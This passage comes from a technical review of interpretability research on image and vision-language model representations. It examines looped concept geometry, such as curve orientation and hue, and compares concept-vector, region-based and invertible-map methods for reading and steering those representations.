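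Fel and colleagues also gave the blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many they used. One measure, stable rank, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 for a circle. Its average levelled off at about three, so they conclude that a typical concept in DINOv3 has between two and four dimensions. Another measure, effective rank, counts weak directions more heavily. In two of the three variants, it came to about 10 of the 16 dimensions. The estimate of two to four therefore counts only the dominant dimensions. A count above one also doesn't imply a curve, since a flat, evenly filled disc needs two dimensions too.

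### The orientation of a curved line

The clearest case of a loop is in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), an older network whose early layers have neurons that respond to curved lines, each within its own range of orientations. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to find more features that fill most of the gaps between these neurons. Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds at every orientation.

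To see its shape, they turned an artificial curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution at each step. They then split the path these contributions trace into Fourier modes. The first mode is a loop that goes round once while the curve makes a full turn, the second goes round twice, and so on. The first three modes account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second mode repeats after half a turn, so it gives the curve's orientation but not which way it bulges. This may explain an earlier observation that some curve neurons respond again after 180 degrees.

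A closed path is expected, because turning a curve by 360 degrees gives the same picture. The share of variance in each mode is more informative. If each mode traces a circle at right angles to the others, the best single direction captures only about 30 per cent of the variance, so a straight line describes orientation poorly in this layer.

Even a noisy path can be split into Fourier modes, so Fel and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the second and third modes in the network. They kept the first mode and replaced everything else with noise of the same overall strength. The second and third modes then carried about 0.04 per cent each, hundreds of times less than in the network, so noise does not explain the network's values.

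Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons all read from one continuous curve, which earlier methods had broken into pieces. The same measurements also fit the reverse description, in which separate neurons together produce the curve. A neuron with a narrow preferred range has a peaked response, which contains higher Fourier modes. A set of such neurons with evenly spaced preferences would produce this kind of loop without any further structure. Fel and colleagues also report the modes only for orientation, so we can't tell whether tight and gentle curves in an image trace the same loop, as they would have to if orientation and curvature added.

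### A warped circle of hues

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the colour wheel in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. These models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. The researchers made pictures of a centred square in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel of HSV, a standard system for specifying colours on a computer. For each hue, they computed a factor vector in the usual way and scaled it to length 1.

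Scaling the vectors to length 1 puts them on a sphere, which a straight line meets in at most two points. A hundred distinct vectors therefore could not have formed a line, so the interesting part of the result is the shape they formed.

In all three models, the hues formed a closed loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the loop was distorted, with the greens close together. The cosine between two hues also fell over the first 90 degrees of separation, reached a minimum somewhere beyond that, and then rose again, whereas on a circle it would fall steadily to −1 for opposite colours.

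Higher Fourier modes would have this effect. If a loop goes once round one plane and twice round another, with equal radii, the cosine between two hues that are Δ degrees apart is

½ cos Δ + ½ cos 2Δ

It falls to −0.56 at about 104 degrees and returns to 0 at 180. The hue loops may therefore resemble the orientation loop in InceptionV1, although Savietto and colleagues did not measure the modes.

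The three models agree closely on how similar hues are to each other, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their full similarity tables. The distortions also match how the models behave. In one task, a model had to choose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a target colour. Its confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how far the chosen colour stood out in hue-vector similarity, and at 0.60 to 0.66 with how far it stood out in colour-wheel distance.

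The cause of the distortion is less clear. Savietto and colleagues at first attribute the bunching of greens to language, since a wide range of hues shares the word "green", but they later leave open whether it comes from the language model. The HSV wheel could also be partly responsible, because equal steps on it do not look equally large to people and a long stretch of it looks much the same green. An image encoder trained without captions would make a useful comparison. Modell and colleagues found a loop in the vectors that a text model computes for sentences about named colours, so language can produce one without any pictures.

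All 100 pictures showed a square, so the loop could have a different size or shape for other objects. A coarser test with six colours and six shapes gives some evidence that it doesn't. The similarity between two coloured shapes depended on whether they shared a colour or a shape, and hardly at all on which colour or shape they shared. One would expect this if colour and shape add, and it fits with the researchers' success in changing the colour a model reports by swapping colour vectors.

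### Lighting

The direction of light has a topological problem of its own. One can describe the sun's position by its azimuth a, the compass direction, and its elevation e above the horizon. When the sun is directly overhead, changing the azimuth changes nothing in the picture. If azimuth and elevation added, azimuth would have the same effect at every elevation, and would therefore have no effect at all. They have to count as a single factor whose values form a dome:

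(cos e × cos a, cos e × sin a, sin e)

For a matt surface that faces the sun and lies outside any shadow, brightness is a weighted sum of these three numbers, with weights that depend on the surface's tilt. A curved surface in three dimensions, rather than a straight line, would therefore be a natural code for the direction of light.

Fel and colleagues tested lighting in DINOv3, but not whether it follows a straight line. They rendered 3D models of 12 objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, as the sun moved around each one at elevations from 15 to 90 degrees. Among three-dimensional blocks fitted to the final layer's image-patch vectors, they searched for those whose contributions varied with the lighting in the same way across all 12 objects. Two blocks stood out, both active for every object. One followed luminance, the amount of sunlight that reaches the object, and the other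 followed the amount of shadow.

In their plots, the length of the luminance block's coordinates rises and falls with the true luminance at every elevation. They give no correlation or error for this match, and no measure of curvature. They also chose the two blocks using the same renderings on which they show the match. The study's dictionaries contain 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and the best of thousands would match fairly well by chance alone, so new objects would have made a stronger test.

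Even a perfect match would not show that lighting follows a curve. Luminance and the length of a block's coordinates are both single quantities, so a straight direction whose strength grows with the light would fit just as well. Fel and colleagues add that position within the block orders patches by illumination, but one direction can do that too. The sun's direction could trace a loop or a dome, but neither block tracks it. Fel and colleagues also expect a sparse autoencoder to split lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity, but they show no comparison with one for these renderings.

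The blocks worked for every object, but Aubry and Russell found that at most 7 per cent of the effect of moving a lamp was common to all objects. These results may be compatible, because the two studies measured different things. A block for patches can respond to sunlit surfaces wherever they are, whereas Aubry and Russell used vectors for whole pictures, which also depend on where those surfaces are. Lighting could therefore be a shared feature of patches and still interact strongly with shape in the whole picture.

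### Can straight features produce a curve?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that curved structure is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. In their version, the weights of the directions are never negative. Curves can arise because related features are active together. Imagine three colour features that prefer red, green and blue, each with a strength of cos(h − preferred hue), or zero where the cosine is negative:

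| Hue | Red feature | Green feature | Blue feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Magenta | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each feature has a fixed direction and varies only in strength. But as the hue changes, one feature weakens while the next strengthens, and the representation moves around a closed loop.

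Peng and colleagues looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder that had learned 131,072 directions from the text vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns text and images into vectors. They gave the embedding model 374 strong colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use. A principal component analysis of the strengths of only eight features arranged the colours similarly to an analysis of the full vectors of 3,072 numbers. Twelve features for months did the same for the 366 days of the year.

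Peng and colleagues chose the features by inspecting them and compared the shapes by eye, so this is a demonstration rather than a measurement. All the inputs were text, so the result does not show that the loops in vision networks consist of such features. The eight colour features also respond to images, and the researchers list the paintings that activate each one most strongly, but they did not trace the loop with images.

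Both accounts can describe the same vectors and allow hue to add to shape, but they differ on which parts are basic. Fel and colleagues hold that the separate features are pieces of a curve, which a sparse autoencoder cuts up because it can use only a few directions at once. If so, larger autoencoders should cut the curve into finer pieces. Peng and colleagues predict that common features persist as the autoencoder grows, and about 70 per cent of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. However, that figure covers text features of all kinds, and the colour features could be an exception. The shorter descriptions of DINOv3's patches are evidence for blocks, but a shorter description need not correspond to the parts that later layers use.

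The choice between the two accounts makes little difference for steering. Yellow is at (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the table. Strengthening the red feature to 1 gives (1, 0.5, 0), which matches no hue, because in this code the green feature is always inactive when the red one is fully active.

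## What goes wrong in interpretability methods that assume a sum, and what are the alternatives?

Steering can fail even when a factor follows a straight line, because researchers have to estimate the line's direction from example pictures. Their estimate is usually either the weights of a linear readout or the difference between two averages, and these can point in very different directions.

### Concept activation vectors

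In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector, a direction that stands for a concept such as "striped". According to *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022), a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records one layer's vectors for them, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights w are the concept activation vector.

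The vector then serves to estimate whether stripes matter to the network's decisions. Let p(z) be the probability of "zebra" that the later layers compute from the representation z. Its gradient ∇p lists how fast p changes with each number in z. The sensitivity for one picture is

w · ∇p(z)

and the class's score, known as TCAV, is the share of zebra pictures for which this product is positive.

The classifier requires only that a linear readout can detect stripes. The score also requires that adding w to a representation has the same effect as adding stripes to the picture. Adding stripes must therefore move the representation in the same direction for every picture, and w must point in that direction. If other factors move the representation in directions that are not perpendicular to the stripe direction, w will usually point elsewhere.

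The error can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In an earlier example, a step in colour added (1, 0), a step in viewpoint added (1, 1), and the colour readout had the weights (1, −1). Suppose the gradient of some class probability is (1, 2). The true effect of the colour step is (1, 0) · (1, 2) = 1, so it makes the class more likely. Using the readout's weights instead gives (1, −1) · (1, 2) = −1, which wrongly suggests that the step makes the class less likely.

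Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured the problem in trained networks. They made pairs of pictures that differ only in one concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a printed timestamp, or a hand X-ray at normal and raised brightness. The difference between the network's vectors for the two pictures gives the concept's true direction. They compared this direction with a classifier's weights and with the difference between the average vectors of pictures with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of a VGG network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, although the classifier's weights separated the pictures better.

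### Changing the colour a model reports

Savietto and colleagues tested both kinds of vector causally in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, the models in which they found the warped circle of hues. They computed vectors for six colours from drawings of coloured shapes. They then used 60 photographs, ten per colour. They replaced each object's colour inside the model with each of the other five, making 300 edits, and asked the model what colour the object was.

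Each edit changes the vector h of every image token. With concept vectors v of length 1, turning red into blue gives

h − [h · v(red)] v(red) + [h · v(red)] v(blue)

The dot product estimates how much red the token contains, and the edit adds the same amount of blue. The table shows how often the model reported the new colour, in per cent.

| Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
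| Readout weights | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Readout weights, main components only | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Averages | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

The averages came from flat drawings with one shade per colour, yet they worked on photographs of varied objects in natural light. They should have transferred much less well if the contribution of "red" depended heavily on the object or the lighting. This is probably the best causal evidence that colour is roughly additive. The test is lenient, though, because an edited vector only has to be close enough to "blue" for the model to choose that word, and it could still be far from the vector of a real blue rose.

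Shape gave much weaker results. On photographs of objects with a recognisable shape, edits using averages succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time in Qwen, 1.1 per cent in InternVL and 25.8 per cent in Gemma. In Qwen, 86 per cent of edits that started from a star worked, but only 1 per cent of those that started from a square. Savietto and colleagues suggest that drawn shapes, such as a circle, are a poor guide to shape in real objects, such as a round swimming pool.

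Savietto and colleagues also replaced whole objects in drawings, for example a red square with a blue triangle. An edit succeeded if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third. Edits using averages succeeded in 78.1 per cent of cases in Qwen, 35.9 in InternVL and 75.3 in Gemma, while those using readout weights never exceeded 2 per cent. The result supports sums of objects, as the object-level edits in CLIP did. They take it as a sign that the models bind colour to shape additively, but "red square" had its own average, separate from those for "red" and "square", so the result doesn't show that an object is the sum of its attributes. The three objects also never shared a colour or shape, whereas most of the failed edits in CLIP involved objects that did.

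### Why an accurate readout can steer badly

The colour readouts that failed in Qwen and Gemma had classified at least 99.6 per cent of new drawings correctly. A representation with two numbers shows how an accurate readout can fail. Suppose the first number is 10 above average for red and 10 below for blue, but the kind of object also shifts it by up to 20 in either direction. The second number is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and depends on nothing else. The later layers use only the first number, together with information about the object from elsewhere.

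A readout can identify the colour perfectly from the second number alone, with weights (0, 1). Steering a red object at (30, 1) with these weights moves it to (30, −1), which changes nothing for the later layers. Swapping the factor vectors instead subtracts the red vector (10, 1) and adds the blue vector (−10, −1), which moves the object to (10, −1), where its blue version lies. Training a readout favours numbers that reliably indicate the colour, however little they change, whereas averaging includes every change at its actual size.

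The edit formula requires orthogonality as well as additivity. At (30, 1), most of the dot product with v(red) comes from the object, so the formula counts the object's contribution as redness and moves the vector to about (−29.6, −5.0), far past the correct point. This error may often be small in the pretrained encoders discussed earlier, where different factors were on average 83 to 85 degrees apart. The formula does not require straightness, because every colour has its own vector.

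For the colour-shape pairs, Savietto and colleagues also trained a simpler readout on the average of all image tokens. It classified 73 to 89 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 98 per cent or more for the original readout. But its weights worked better for steering. In Qwen, they succeeded in 53.5 per cent of cases, whereas the original readout's weights failed every time. This may be partly because the original readout uses the same weights to select relevant tokens and to classify them.

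In the comparison with averages, the readouts were learned from crowded scenes but the averages came from pictures of a single shape, so some of the gap could be due to the pictures. However, Pahde and colleagues computed both kinds of vector from the same pictures, and their results also favour averages.

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, found that vectors that separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it may still combine badly. They scored CLIP's vectors for single CLEVR objects against concept vectors for colours and shapes, then trained a linear model to detect combinations such as "red sphere" from those scores. Concept vectors averaged from labelled pictures gave perfect average precision. Vectors from a form of matrix factorisation, which looks for recurring components without labels, reached only 0.78, although they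 separated pictures well. On bird photographs, averages scored 0.81 and random vectors 0.45. As in Vaish and colleagues' tests, though, detecting combinations from separate attribute and object scores doesn't prove that the vectors add.

### Correlated examples

Averages also fail if the concepts are correlated in the examples. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) added timestamps and white boxes to celebrity portraits. Half of the pictures with a timestamp also had a box, compared with 10 per cent of those without a timestamp.

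Suppose a timestamp adds exactly (1, 0) to the representation and a box adds exactly (0, 1). If half of the pictures with a timestamp contain a box, but only a tenth of those without a timestamp do, the two groups average (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.1). Taking the difference as the timestamp's concept vector gives (1, 0.4), so subtracting this vector to remove a timestamp also removes four tenths of a box. If half of all pictures have a timestamp, the same method gives roughly (0.48, 1) for the box. The two concept vectors are then only about 43 degrees apart, although the network represents the concepts at right angles.

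The same thing happens with faces. Erogullari and colleagues computed a vector for "wearing a necktie" in a model that can turn edited representations back into pictures. Adding this vector produced neckties, but also moustaches and glasses, because all three are more common among the men in the collection.

Their remedy is to adjust all concept vectors together, penalizing every pair that is not at right angles. The adjusted vector added a necktie without the moustache or glasses. They also tested this on a VGG network that had learned to associate timestamps with blond hair. Removing the unadjusted timestamp vector helped slightly on pictures with timestamps but clearly reduced accuracy on pictures without them. When the adjusted vector was removed instead, the network did well on both.

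In the numerical example, rotating the two vectors apart by equal amounts would bring each within 2 degrees of its true direction. But the penalty assumes that the network keeps the concepts at right angles. Some of the 40 attributes in the collection are closely related, such as different hair colours. Stein and colleagues found that the vectors for different values of one factor are generally not orthogonal. After the adjustment, the vector for "young" was noticeably worse at separating the pictures.

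Least squares, the remedy for incomplete grids discussed earlier, avoids this assumption. In the example, it recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly, as long as some pictures show a timestamp without a box or a box without a timestamp. It can't correct for a correlated property that nobody has labelled.

A tilted vector also doesn't show whether the correlation affects only the estimate or the network as well. A network trained on such pictures might itself represent neckties partly through features for moustaches. Comparing pairs of pictures that differ only in the necktie would settle this.

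### Overlap and visual search

Concept vectors overlap even when the examples are perfectly balanced. If the vectors for "red square" and "red circle" are sums, both contain u(red). The size of the overlap can be calculated for six colours and six shapes if all the vectors have equal length, each factor's vectors are evenly spread, and the two factors are orthogonal. Two objects that share one attribute then have a cosine of 0.4, while objects that share neither have a cosine of −0.2.

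Savietto and colleagues tested whether this overlap predicts mistakes. They showed the three models pictures of up to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. For each picture, they found the highest cosine between the target's vector and any other object's vector. They then grouped the pictures by this value and computed accuracy in each group.

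Accuracy fell as the cosine rose, with a correlation between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar objects made the models more likely to miss a target that was present or report one that was absent.

These correlations are between groups, so they overstate how well one could predict the answer for a single picture. The cosine also depends mainly on whether two objects share a colour or shape, so the errors might come from some other difficulty with shared attributes rather than from overlap between the vectors. Testing whether overlap causes the errors would require changing it inside a model while keeping the pictures the same.

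### SpLiCE: images as sums of words

Overlap is unavoidable in SpLiCE, a method that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, designed to describe a CLIP image vector in words. Its vocabulary has 15,000 entries, 10,000 common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from web captions, far more than there are dimensions to hold them at right angles. The method looks for a short weighted sum of their text vectors that points in nearly the same direction as the image vector:

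image ≈ a₁ · word₁ + a₂ · word₂ + …

The weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. A typical description uses 10 to 30 words. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions, so the method first subtracts the mean image vector from the image vectors and the mean text vector from the text vectors.

SpLiCE assumes that concepts combine by addition and that each word has one fixed direction along which only the strength varies. Bhalla and colleagues also list the assumption that CLIP ignores "nonsemantic" properties such as lighting and camera orientation. This last assumption is doubtful, since linear readouts in the grid tests could recover camera height and an object's position from CLIP's vectors.

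To check that CLIP's vector for a combined input is close to a sum of the vectors for its parts, Bhalla and colleagues put one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter. They then found the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors that came closest to the vector of the joined image. For ImageNet photographs, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine between the weighted sum and the joined image's vector was 0.76. For two joined texts, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47, and the cosine was 0.88.

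Weights near one half suggest an average, but a cosine of 0.76 leaves about 42 per cent of the vector's squared length unexplained. Some of the fit would also appear with unrelated photographs, because CLIP's image vectors all point partly in the same direction. The published numbers imply that two of the photographs have a cosine of about 1/3. If so, fitting a weighted sum of their vectors to the vector of an unrelated photograph would still give weights of 0.25 and a cosine of 0.41.

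The test is even weaker as evidence about the factors of one object, because the two pictures occupy different patches, while an object's colour, shape and lighting affect the same patches. It therefore supports representing separate objects as a sum, but provides little evidence about whether the effects of lighting and shape add together.

SpLiCE's sums classify pictures almost as accurately as the CLIP vectors they replace, although they remain some distance from those vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to nonsemantic information, but it could equally include interactions, such as which object is red. The vocabulary already makes some allowance for interactions. It leaves out two-word phrases whose vectors are very close to the average of their words' vectors, so the phrases that remain are those that a sum describes less well.

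These gaps may not matter much for summarising a collection. Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE to find that many of the women in CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs, wear swimwear. Finding such a pattern requires the right words but not an exact sum.

### Regions in place of directions

One alternative does not use directions. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a network can separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras linearly without separating striped animals from plain ones. For example, put tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones, because being striped depends only on the interaction between the two coordinates.

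The concept activation regions method represents a concept by the part of the space where its examples lie. It uses a support vector classifier with a kernel, a function that measures how close two vectors are. Roughly, a new picture counts as striped if it is closer to striped examples than to plain ones. The region can be curved or in several pieces, so none of the four linear claims has to hold.

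Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with directions on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs. With 200 examples that had a concept and 200 that didn't, regions were more accurate on new examples, especially in later layers. They then compared the share of each class that lay inside each region with the share that human annotators had labelled with the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. TCAV scores had correlations of 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 with the annotators' shares.

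The design of that second comparison favours regions, because TCAV measures how an output would respond to more of a concept, which need not match how common the concept is. For example, a network's zebra output might not depend on stripes, even if all its zebra images contain them. Regions show where a concept occurs in the representation, but they don't provide a vector to add, so they can't replace concept vectors for steering.

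### Invertible networks

A network can also learn new coordinates in which factors are separate. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, train an invertible map T that turns a representation z into a list of numbers of the same length. They divide this list into blocks, for example one for the digit in a picture, one for its colour and one for everything else. To change the colour, they replace the colour block with another picture's and apply the inverse of T. The original network's remaining layers then process the result.

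The map learns from pairs of pictures that have something in common. For two pictures of the same digit, training makes the digit blocks similar and the other blocks unrelated. It also makes the new coordinates follow independent normal distributions. The factors don't have to add, be orthogonal or follow straight lines in z, since T can be nonlinear. They form an exact sum in the new coordinates because each factor has its own block.

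Random changes to the colour block hardly affected a classifier's answers on coloured digits, but changes to the digit block did affect them. The method also estimates how many dimensions each factor needs. For this classifier, it assigned 22 of 64 dimensions to the digit and 11 to colour. For a network trained to reproduce the pictures, which has to preserve colour, it assigned 12 to the digit and 19 to colour.

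Correlations in the data can also make a direction meant for one attribute change another. Esser and colleagues trained a map on celebrity faces without image pairs, then computed a direction for beards from the average difference between bearded and beardless faces. In three of their four examples, moving along this direction also changed the person's apparent gender.

More recent nonlinear methods include averages on curved embedding spaces and the block-sparse features described earlier. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* adds a way to edit a value along a curve. The model represents the robot's wrist angle along an arc, so adding a fixed vector can't change the angle by the same amount at every position. The researchers trained a small network to map the model's internal vectors onto a circle and back. They could then rotate the point on the circle by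 20 or 40 degrees and add the resulting change to the original vector.

The edit moved the robot in the opposite direction. For each degree the researchers added to the represented angle, the model's next command turned the wrist back by about a third of a degree. They conclude that the edit changed the model's estimate of the current angle and that the command was a correction. So even an edit that follows the right curve can have an unexpected effect, depending on how the later layers use the factor.

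### When the map does the work

Flexible maps make success harder to interpret. Recall the toy network with the vectors (s, t, s × t), in which a third of the variance is interaction between colour and category. Consider the map

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c − a × b)

This map is invertible, since adding a × b back restores the original vector, and it turns every vector into (s, t, 0). The factors now add exactly, although the network has not changed. Esser and colleagues build their map from similar layers, which shift and scale some of the numbers by amounts computed from the others.

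*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that explains a network by matching it to a simple algorithm. An invertible map converts a layer's vector into new coordinates, some of which are assigned to each step of the algorithm. The researcher swaps these coordinates between two inputs, maps the result back, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for a task the network solves. The main conditions are that, at every layer, different inputs have different vectors and every answer can be produced from some vector.

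In practice, such nonlinear maps worked even for networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, randomly initialised models matched the algorithm perfectly on held-out sentences. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. For one algorithm in a simpler task, however, the nonlinear map did no better than about 50 per cent, apparently because it was too small.

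These experiments didn't involve images, but the same problem applies to image representations. A good match after a nonlinear map shows that the information is present and that some vectors lead to the desired answers, but the network itself may not separate the factors.

### Factors without labels

Without labels, a method can also separate factors perfectly and still find the wrong ones. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that one can't determine the underlying factors from pictures alone without assumptions about the data and the method. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the idea of the proof. One can construct two sets of factors that are mixtures of each other but produce exactly the same distribution of pictures, so a representation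 that separates one set must mix the other.

Suppose size x and brightness y are independent and follow normal distributions with the same variance. Now define

a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2

These two mixtures are also independent and normally distributed, and they describe the same pictures. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell whether the basic factors are size and brightness or the two mixtures.

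The unlabelled version of Esser and colleagues' method has this ambiguity. Its training loss depends on the length of the new vector and on how much the map stretches or compresses volumes. Rotating the new coordinates changes neither, so the loss is the same for every rotation of the axes. Labelled pairs identify which block of coordinates corresponds to each factor, but the axes within a block remain arbitrary.

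The theorem allows for any data, but real images may have enough structure to make some factors easier to find. If so, the method's assumptions matter and need separate evidence.

### Separating the model's structure from the map's

The most direct control for a flexible map, too, is to train the same kind of map on the same examples, using an untrained copy of the network. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps would have failed this control, because they also worked on randomly initialised models.

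Varying the map's complexity also helps. In Sutter and colleagues' largest language model, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later. Training had therefore made the relevant information easier to separate, which the eight-layer map alone would not have shown. Sutter and colleagues found no principled limit on how complex a map can be, so comparing maps of different complexity is more informative than a single score.

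Testing on new pictures alone is too lenient, since the random models passed on new sentences. A stricter test would leave out entire combinations of factors. For example, the map could be trained without blue chairs and then used to turn a red chair blue. The edited vector should lie close to that of a real blue chair, and the chair's shape and viewpoint should stay the same.

Researchers should also train the map without the outputs they use to judge it. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps directly on the answers the maps were supposed to produce. Esser and colleagues trained theirs only on pairs of representations, so the classifier's insensitivity to colour was independent evidence. The unexpected movement of the robot's wrist is convincing for the same reason, since the researchers had not trained the edit to produce it.

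Artificial data with a known structure can show whether a method would produce the same result even if the model lacked the structure it reports. The robot study used this control for its claim that the model represents short and long distances along separate directions. It applied the same analysis to artificial vectors that encoded distance along a single direction. The two directions found in these vectors were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95, compared with 0.04 in the robot model, so the analysis does not create the separation by itself.
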